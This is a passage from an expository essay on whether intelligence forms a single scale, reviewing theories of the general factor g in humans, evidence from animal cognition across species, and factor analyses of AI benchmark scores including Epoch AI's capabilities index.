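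The theory proposes several executive processes rather than a single executive ability that replaces *g*. Different tests need different mixtures of these processes, and no single process has to be involved in every test. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and occupation but does not cause them. They concede that researchers still define executive processes too loosely, which makes it hard to predict how much a new test will depend on each one.

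### Training, genes, brain damage and development

Since correlations alone can't separate these explanations, psychologists have looked at what happens when one ability changes. Training one ability usually does little for the rest. In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people practise mental tasks online for six weeks. The participants improved at every task they practised, but not at untrained tasks, even closely related ones. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme covered 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. People improved on memory tests similar to the training tasks, but the researchers found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic relative to people who did a different activity.

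These results are a problem for process overlap theory, since improving executive processes should help with nearly everything. Its defenders can reply that the training taught people tricks for particular memory tasks without improving their executive processes. The results are less of a problem for mutualism than they seem, because in the simulation above, raising one ability eventually raises each of the others by only a sixth as much, and six weeks may be too short for even that.

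Schooling has larger effects. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of school raised IQ scores by about one to five points. But an earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues used data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten more tests at about 70. Its results suggest that education improves particular skills directly rather than through *g*, so an IQ score can rise even if *g* does not.

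Genetic studies also find a general factor, but this is consistent with all four explanations. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large health database, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 percent of the genetic variation in the tests, with a range from 9 to 95 percent. Many genetic variants evidently influence many abilities. Variants acting on a common cause would produce this pattern, but Thomson's bonds could be genetic too, and under mutualism a variant that affected only memory would come to be associated with every ability that memory helps.

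Brain damage can impair a patient's verbal skills and spare spatial ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used the same general ability for both. They acknowledge the reply that the damage may affect only the specific abilities below *g* in the hierarchy.

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use the same evidence to argue against *g*'s rivals. Local brain damage mostly causes local deficits, but if abilities support one another, as mutualism claims, losing one should harm the rest. If we destroy one of the 16 abilities in the mutualism simulation and let the others settle, each falls from about 12 units to 10, a drop of almost three standard deviations. Most patients show no such decline. Mutualism fits this evidence only if abilities need one another mainly while they are growing. Protzko and Colom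 conclude that hierarchical models with *g* fit the evidence, as may one version of the bonds model. The hierarchical models fit partly because they allow damage at any level, so it is hard to see which pattern of damage would count against them.

More recent studies have mapped which brain damage goes with low *g*. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, gave 23 tests to 473 patients with focal brain damage. A statistical model with *g* fitted the scores better than one with only correlated abilities, although it was also more flexible. Low *g* was associated with damage to parts of the left hemisphere and the connections between them. After the researchers separated out *g*, the maps for language, memory and other specific abilities overlapped less. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*,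 studied 182 patients and found that *g* and executive function depended on much the same network of frontal and parietal regions. Both process overlap theory and the view that this network is the physical basis of a general ability would predict this.

The best evidence for mutualism comes from following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and visual reasoning puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A model with influence in both directions fitted far better than one with a common *g*, or one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary. But the study had only two tests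 and two occasions, and the average reasoning score rose only from 29.0 to 29.6. Something unmeasured, such as a habit of reading, could also have helped both abilities.

If mutualism alone explained the general factor, correlations between abilities should strengthen as children grow. Kievit and colleagues acknowledge that studies have not clearly found this, and that some suggest the structure of *g* is fairly stable between two and a half and ten years old.

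Average scores can rise from one generation to the next without abilities rising together. Scores on a test of visual reasoning have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only two or three points in half a century. If the gains came only from an increase in one common cause, the tests that load most heavily on the general factor, which usually include vocabulary, should have gained most. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and finds that scores rose while the positive correlations between tests weakened.

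Each of the four explanations has problems, but they are compatible with one another. A few broad causes, some shared processes and some mutual reinforcement between abilities during childhood could all contribute to the same correlations.

### Gould, Thurstone and the rotation of factors

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken *g*, a statistic, for a real thing, an error called reification. Factor analysis will find a strong general factor in any set of quantities that rise together. Gould's example included his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle, which no one would attribute to a single cause.

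Gould also argued that *g* depends on a choice about how to describe the data. Imagine two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65, and tests of different kinds at 0.33. Two sets of loadings reproduce these figures equally well:

| | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Each spatial test | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

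We can plot each test as a point, using its two loadings as coordinates. Switching from the left-hand pair of factors to the right-hand pair just rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The points stay where they are, but the general factor disappears.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used rotations of this kind in 1938 to analyse 56 tests. He reported seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, spatial ability and memory, instead of *g*. Gould took this to show that the mathematics alone does not establish that either *g* or Thurstone's abilities are real.

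The standard reply is that the right-hand factors don't quite fit the clusters. Each verbal test still loads 0.21 on the spatial factor, because the axes have to stay at right angles. If we let the axes tilt until each runs through its own cluster, every test loads 0.81 on its own factor and zero on the other. The verbal and spatial factors then correlate at 0.33 / 0.65, or 0.51, and we bring back *g*, as a higher-order factor, to account for that correlation. Thurstone eventually accepted correlated factors and a general factor above them.

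This reply answers the argument from rotation, because rotation can't remove the positive correlations, but it doesn't answer the charge of reification. Bonds and mutualism also produce a higher-order *g*, without anything general underneath. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical index, from theoretical *g*, the brain mechanism that produces it. Gould was right that psychometric *g* doesn't establish that theoretical *g* exists. Tredoux replies that Thomson's supporters reify almost as much, because they posit many unseen bonds in place of one unseen factor.

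An index can still be useful. A cost-of-living index can rank cities well enough for someone deciding where to move, even though the cost of living isn't a thing inside an economy. The ranking depends on which goods the index includes.

### Gardner's and Sternberg's theories

Some psychologists object to the choice of abilities that IQ tests measure. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued that the tests cover only a few of the abilities that deserve to be called intelligence. He proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using one's body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence, for recognising and classifying things in nature. He drew up the list by asking, for example, whether brain damage could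 destroy an ability while sparing others, whether some people were prodigies at it, and whether it had a plausible evolutionary history, rather than by deriving it from test scores.

In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory that there are eight intelligences. They gave 200 adults 16 tests, two for each intelligence. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests mostly had substantial loadings on a general factor. The bodily tests had much lower loadings, as did some others that depended on the senses or on personality. So the abilities that were fairly independent look less like thinking than the ones that shared a general factor.

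Gardner replied that the tests correlated because most of them relied on linguistic and logical skills, whatever they were supposed to measure. He argued that a fair test of musical intelligence would have people make music. His objection has some merit, because tests that share a format can correlate for that reason alone. But Gardner has not produced tests that he considers fair and that show eight independent abilities. In a 2006 review, Lynn Waterhouse concluded that the theory lacked adequate empirical support, and most intelligence researchers agree. Gardner doesn't deny that *g* exists, but he doubts that it matters much outside school-like tasks.

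Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory, from 1985, divides intelligence into three parts. Analytical intelligence is the kind that IQ tests measure, creative intelligence is the ability to deal with novelty, and practical intelligence is the ability to solve everyday problems. Unlike Gardner, Sternberg built tests of his theory. In the Rainbow Project, published in 2006, he and his colleagues gave about a thousand students new tests of all three. Adding the results to school grades and scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, improved predictions of first-year college grades.

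But the three abilities did not separate cleanly. The multiple-choice tests clustered whether they were meant to be analytical, creative or practical, so the format seems to have mattered more than the type of intelligence. The psychologist Nathan Brody reanalysed an earlier set of Sternberg's data and found that the three abilities correlated substantially, as a theory with *g* would predict. Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that the evidence for practical intelligence was thin and covered few occupations. Sternberg answered that people's practical know-how predicts their success at work even after accounting for IQ. That would make know-how a useful addition to IQ, but it would not show that it is a separate intelligence.

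Neither theory has overturned the positive manifold. But if we count musical performance and bodily skill as intelligence, a single score describes a person less fully, and it is less common for one person to match or beat another on every ability.

### What each explanation implies for a single scale

All four explanations allow us to rank people by *g*, but they differ on whether the ranking could extend to other kinds of mind. It could extend most easily if *g* has a single cause. If that cause were the speed of mental processing, for example, we could measure it in a crow or a computer, even in natural units. But greater speed might not bring greater ability in a mind built differently. Electronic circuits have switched far faster than nerve cells for decades, but for most of that time computers couldn't hold a conversation.

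If Thomson was right, a person's place in the ranking is based on a total over a pool of bonds. People can be compared because they have versions of the same bonds and take tests that sample them. Another kind of mind might have different bonds, and then there would be no common total for comparing it with people.

According to mutualism, one number describes people well because their abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A machine's abilities need not develop this way, since engineers can build a system that plays chess without building one that understands stories. If process overlap theory is right, people's scores on different tests rise and fall together largely because of limits on attention and control. A mind without those limits, or with different ones, could be very good at one task and very bad at another.

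The dispute now extends to AI research. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that scores on AI benchmarks could correlate because the models share a mechanism for drawing inferences, because they learned from much the same data, or because newer models are better at everything.

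## Tests of general intelligence in animals

Researchers look for general intelligence in animals in two ways. One is to give many animals of the same species a set of different tasks, as Spearman did with schoolchildren, and check whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. The other is to compare the average performance of whole species and check whether the same species tend to do better across tasks. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews both kinds of study, using *g* for a general factor within a species and *G* for one across species.

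Finding a clear order across species doesn't establish that there is a *g* within each species, or vice versa. If all the rats in a laboratory were clones of one rat, and all the monkeys clones of one monkey, the monkeys might beat the rats at everything, though there would be no *g* in either species. Rats and monkeys could also each have a strong *g* while rats did better on half the tasks and monkeys did better on the other half.

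### Test batteries within a species

In 2003 the psychologist Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks: fearing a signal, staying put to avoid something unpleasant, finding their way through a maze, telling smells apart and navigating in water. The laboratory chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible (Sauce and Matzel, 2013, *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*). Performance correlated positively across all five tasks, and a single factor explained 38 percent of the differences between mice. Most later mouse studies, with between 21 and 241 animals, found similar results.

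This looks close to the 40 to 50 percent typical of human tests, but the resemblance is partly an artefact of the method. Animal researchers usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. With *k* tasks, the best sum always captures at least 1/*k* of it, so five completely unrelated tasks would still give 20 percent. If the average correlation between tasks is *r*, the share is at least

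(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For five tasks and a share of 38 percent, *r* can't be more than about 0.22.

Scores on different cognitive tasks correlate more weakly, on average, in non-human animals than in humans. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) pools 47,231 correlations from 122 human test batteries. The averages for different pairs of abilities are all positive and mostly range from 0.30 to 0.50 or higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.185 means that an animal that beats another at one task will also beat it at a second about 56 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, the figure is 63 percent.

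Measurement noise may explain some of this gap. An animal's performance can vary from day to day, and many tasks yield only a few trials per animal. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction for this noise would double the average correlation to 0.37, which is within the human range. But nobody knows the reliability of most of these tasks well enough to apply the correction with confidence.

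Results also vary widely between studies. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) reports no significant correlations between tasks in wild striped mice, although the researchers tested 63 of them on at least one task. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), 31 birds took nine tasks. The researchers tried all 84 ways of choosing six of the nine and found a significant single factor in only 14. Among 16 New Zealand robins that took six tasks, the first component explained 34 percent of the variation, but with so few birds, it would typically explain about a third by chance alone. By contrast, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports that most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans, with song sparrows as an exception.

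Studies of chimpanzees disagree about whether they have a *g*. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks found two factors but no *g*. William Hopkins and colleagues later tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks from much the same battery and found a *g*, which they estimated to be about 53 percent heritable. The earlier analysis also found no *g* in 105 human toddlers, so its failure to find one in chimpanzees isn't strong evidence that they lack it.

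When researchers find a *g* in animals, it might reflect something other than intelligence, such as calmness. Matzel's group checked this in 43 mice by taking 21 further measures, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. Fear, general activity and physical fitness did not explain *g*, though mice with a higher *g* tended to explore more. In other experiments, mice with a higher *g* had better selective attention, and training working memory raised the mice's *g*. Together, these results are better evidence that *g* reflects intelligence than positive correlations between test scores alone.

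Several commentators on the review think it still reads too much into the statistics. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction from which we can't infer how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also object to ranking species by cognitive ability. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, find that the review uses "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent. Thomson and Gould raised the same doubts about general intelligence in people, and the doubts are stronger for animals because the correlations are weaker and the samples smaller.

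### An order among primates

The most direct test of a common order across species is *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, by Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006). They collected decades of experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of apes, monkeys and lemurs. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as getting food around an obstacle, remembering where it was hidden and picking the odd one out of three objects. Different procedures gave 30 separate rankings, most of them covering only a few genera. The model behind the analysis treats the performance of genus *i* in procedure *j* as

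*Z*ᵢⱼ = θᵢ + ηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the overall ability of the genus, ηᵢ is a bonus or penalty for the kind of problem in that procedure, and εᵢⱼ is error. If genera had strong specialities, the η terms would matter. But overall ability alone correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera (85 percent), and adding the η terms did not increase that number. Great apes ranked above the other groups.

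This is good evidence of a rough order, with some qualifications. Random guessing would have got about half of the comparisons right, and the model was tested on the same rankings it was fitted to. Deaner and colleagues also simplified some rankings before the analysis. When genus A clearly outperformed C but B was too close to both to separate from either, they generally ranked the three A, B, C, which turned an incomplete order into a linear one.

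Some of the exceptions may be real. On a task with food stuck on bent wires, macaques came first, guenons second and woolly monkeys third. On an odd-one-out task, woolly monkeys came first and macaques third, while guenons came last, below lemurs. But only four woolly monkeys and two guenons took each test, and one clumsy or distracted guenon could have changed the result. Deaner and colleagues call ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale "flawed". They claim that some primates have an ability that helps with many kinds of problem, so other primates could still have special skills.

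In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched about 4,000 papers for reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation between species, and it correlated with Deaner's measure of overall ability. Most of this behaviour didn't involve a test apparatus, so the agreement suggests that Deaner's measure doesn't just reflect how animals handle the apparatus. The share is much higher than in mice partly because the species range from lemurs to apes, and a more varied sample gives a stronger general factor. Averaging over a species also removes much of the noise in individual scores.

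Studies that mix the two designs have found less evidence of a general factor. An analysis of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks found no common factor, and neither did one of 23 great apes. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual noise and the habits of each species hide a general factor when the species are close in ability. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, handle objects more than gorillas do. If so, the ranking of species is least reliable among those closest in ability.

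### Brain size and self-control

If brain size determined intelligence, we could rank species without testing them. Within primates, it predicts cognitive ability fairly well. Deaner and colleagues reported this finding in their 2007 paper, *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. In a Grand Valley State University news release, Deaner acknowledged that elephants and whales pose a puzzle, because their brains are larger than ours but it is hard to imagine that they are smarter.

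In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison well beyond primates by testing 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tests of self-control they used. In one, an animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, and then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of bumping into it. In the other, food appeared in one place until the experimenter visibly moved it, and the animal had to resist searching in the old place. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Across 11 kinds of primate, the self-control scores correlated at about 0.8 with Deaner's measure of overall ability, which comes from separate data.

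The pattern looks weaker outside monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalyses MacLean's data and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the moved-food task, and that the correlation with brain size held only among them. The figure for birds comes from only three species, so it is weak evidence about birds in general.

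Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws performed about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicted performance among the birds. So brain size may rank species within each group without giving a common scale for birds and apes. Even the right measure of brain size may differ between groups. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted problem-solving, and calls the brain-size hypothesis "highly controversial".

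### Apes, toddlers and number memory

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about half that.

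Toddlers would therefore score about the same as chimpanzees on a test of physical tasks, but far higher on a test of social ones. The children's average is at least as high on both kinds of task, so in this coarse sense they rank above the apes. Herrmann's group concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, and that general intelligence alone doesn't explain the difference. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that only the children had interacted with their own species. A fair comparison might have had chimpanzees demonstrating to chimpanzees. This objection applies much less to the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees did about as well as the children.

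Ravens have since taken a version of the same battery. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), they did about as well overall as the chimpanzees and orangutans, though worse on spatial tasks. The study tested only eight ravens, all hand-raised, but the result makes it hard to place ravens clearly below apes.

In a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to beat humans at a memory task. Five numerals flashed up on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only a fifth of a second, Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right, and university students about 40 percent. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees might have something like photographic memory, which humans lose or never had.

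But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and they matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with trained students the following year. Ayumu also outperformed his mother, so even the original result showed only what one gifted chimpanzee could do. The later studies remove the best-known case of an ape beating humans on a memory test, but they don't show that humans are better at the task, since nobody knows how large groups of equally practised people and chimpanzees would compare.

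### Ladders, trees and the null hypothesis

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for arranging living animals in a series, such as fish, rat, cat and monkey, and treating that series as the course of evolution. They traced the habit to the old idea of a chain of being. Evolution branches, so monkeys aren't descended from cats, or cats from rats, and every living species has been evolving for just as long as the others. The same criticism applies to Bostrom's picture, which treats a mouse and a chimpanzee as stages on the way to a human.

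The criticism rules out inferring a species' rank from its place in the evolutionary tree, but not ranking species by what they can do. Similarly, we can rank cousins by height even though none is another's ancestor. Only tests can settle whether animals have an order of ability, and Deaner's results are a reasonable answer for primates.

In 1982 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed as a null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence at all. He doubted that tests could settle the question, because a species that does worse might see the objects less well, care less about the reward, be more afraid of the experimenter or be unable to make the required movement. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

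Animals' test scores can differ for reasons other than intelligence. Among marmosets and their relatives, females often solve problems better than males, but males are more watchful and less interested in food. When researchers counted only the trials on which males were paying attention, the difference disappeared. A memory test with two hiding places can also mislead, because an animal that picks at random still gets the food half the time and may see little reason to try harder. In *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, the historian of science Rees points out that tests still rely more on sight than on hearing, touch or smell, which suits primates.

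Deaner and colleagues reply that one such factor is unlikely to explain why the same genera do well on many different tasks. This argument works better against poor eyesight or a badly designed lever than against fear of people or low interest in food, which could affect every task. A better safeguard is reversal learning, in which an animal first learns that one of two objects hides food and must then switch when the experimenter swaps them. Because every animal must master the first part, a lack of interest or poor eyesight has already had its effect before the switch. Reversal learning was also the task most closely associated with overall ability in primates.

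One weakness of the null hypothesis is that a defender can always explain a species' failure by proposing another factor that nobody has measured. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, partly accept the hypothesis. They find no ability that some vertebrates have and others completely lack, once researchers allow for context. But they argue that species differ in how much the context must be adjusted for them to succeed, and that this is the main difference in intelligence between them. On their view, if a crow solves a problem however the experimenter presents it and a pigeon solves only a carefully arranged version, the crow is more intelligent. This is a sensible way to think about flexibility, though what counts as "carefully arranged" still depends on what kind of arrangement comes naturally to the human who builds the apparatus.

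### What kind of order the animals support

Scores estimated within one group don't carry over to another, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) also notes, so only comparisons between species are evidence about whether species can be ranked in a single order. These comparisons support a rough order among primates, for tasks that need good eyesight and hands. When birds are included, the order is only partial. Great apes rank above lemurs on most of the evidence, but there is no clear ranking between ravens and chimpanzees.

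Species could also be ranked without a general ability behind the ranking. Burkart and colleagues consider the possibility that species have nested sets of specialised skills, so that monkeys have all the skills lemurs have and more, and apes have all the skills monkeys have and more. Each group would then match or outperform the one before on every skill, and statistics would show a strong *G* even though the skills were separate. They think this unlikely in primates, partly because *G* correlates with brain size and self-control. For ranking, though, it matters little whether the skills are separate, as long as they nest.

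Across more distantly related animals, different mental abilities often don't go together. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, under snow. Birds that store food can have an exceptional memory for places without being exceptional at anything else. Humans do better than nutcrackers on nearly every other task anyone has thought of, but if remembering thousands of hiding places counts, humans may not be better than the bird at everything. A fair test would let people practise first, because practice was an issue in the dispute over whether the chimpanzee Ayumu had a better memory than humans.

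## Statistical studies of AI benchmark scores

AI models have far more tests in common than any group of animals does. Developers publish a new model's scores on many of the benchmarks used for earlier models, and independent groups run further tests. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, so researchers can look for a general factor as Spearman did with his schoolchildren. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt questions on almost any subject.

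### One factor or several

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, as Krakauer reports. The two results may be compatible, because the three factors could have a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy. Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their factor intelligence because it resembled crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. They proposed the name "artificial general achievement" instead.

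Later studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In people, *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores, so a single scale seems to describe AI models better than it describes people.

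Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed in ranking AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means a model that beats another at coding will also beat it at mathematics about 75 percent of the time. For people taking two tests that correlate at 0.40, the equivalent figure is 63 percent. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

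Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for variation in benchmark scores that a single dimension does not explain. It applies principal component analysis, the method most animal researchers use, to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component captures about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second is only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models score high on the second component if, relative to their general level, they are better at tasks such as operating a computer and worse at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The paper calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

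The missing scores make these figures less certain. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which may make the models' profiles look more regular than they are. Percentages from different studies also aren't directly comparable, because a few similar benchmarks will give a larger first component than many varied ones.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

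Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and checked whether the general factor changed over time. The analysis by period uses four benchmarks: multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. Only 22 of the models had scores on all four.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the largest component |
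|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then began to separate models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling knowledge. But the 64 percent figure comes from only four models. With so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a largest component of about 60 percent. The figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether the general factor weakened, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

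The fall from 92 to 80 percent has somewhat better support. When Krakauer adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the figures are 92 and 77 percent, with seven models in each period. This fall came before reasoning models, so they can't have caused it. Krakauer attributes it to developers beginning to specialise after they had all followed the same recipe.

The factor may also look weaker in the later period because that period lasted only six months, compared with 13 for the earlier one. Models released within a short time tend to differ less in ability, and this range restriction weakens correlations, as it does in studies of job performance.

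Krakauer also finds that after removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but much of the negative correlation is a result of arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so removing the factor leaves the differences between each model's scores and its own general level. These differences must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its level on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

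The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Scores in competition mathematics correlate with scores in graduate-level science (0.59), and scores in school arithmetic correlate with scores in programming (0.53). This pattern looks a little like the broad abilities below *g* in people, although it comes from only 19 models.

### Release dates, model size and training data

A general factor among AI models could appear without any general ability behind it. Suppose we tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball. Their scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but studies of AI often combine models released years apart. On one measure in Epoch AI's data, for example, the models range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released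 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any benchmark.

To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark. With this trend removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, and the largest component's share of the variance fell only from 90 to 77 percent. So the general factor isn't just due to newer models being better at everything. But this correction does not remove differences between large and small models released at the same time.

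*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines differences in size between language models, measured by their number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. Kearns analysed results on a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size. In a statistical model that represented size separately, this factor disappeared and the fit to the data improved.

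This result is compatible with a general ability. Larger models might do better at everything because size gives them more of such an ability, in which case separating out size also removes much of the ability from the analysis. The result does show that a factor score may provide little information about a model beyond its size.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A model that learns more from this text will know more law, chemistry and programming, even if knowing one subject doesn't help with the others. The pieces of knowledge would then correspond to Thomson's bonds.

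### A deep or a contingent dimension

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work at once.

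AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, couldn't do anything else. But early large language models, which learned only to predict the next piece of text, outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models of 2024 and 2025 did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because a developer in a deep world would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry. But that data might also improve abilities it wasn't meant for.

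Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension, as they should in a deep world. This test is hard to apply because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make abilities look more separate than they are.

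Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they adapted three psychological tests for AI models and gave them to ten models. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as one would expect in a deep world. But scores on one part, which involved completing visual patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true value of this second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it is only a hint that some abilities are separate.

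An experiment would be better evidence than any correlation. Researchers could make two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and compare the copies on law, geometry and translation. If the extra training improved everything, that would support the deep world. If it improved only programming, that would support the contingent world. Psychologists have tried something similar with brain training, but the people they compared weren't identical to begin with.

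In either world, we can rank today's models on the tasks that developers have worked on. In a deep world, a model's general score would also predict how well it does on tasks that nobody has worked on. In a contingent world, it might not, and progress would stay broad only as long as developers kept paying for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's scores into a single number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and makes it possible to compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits them both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

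score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

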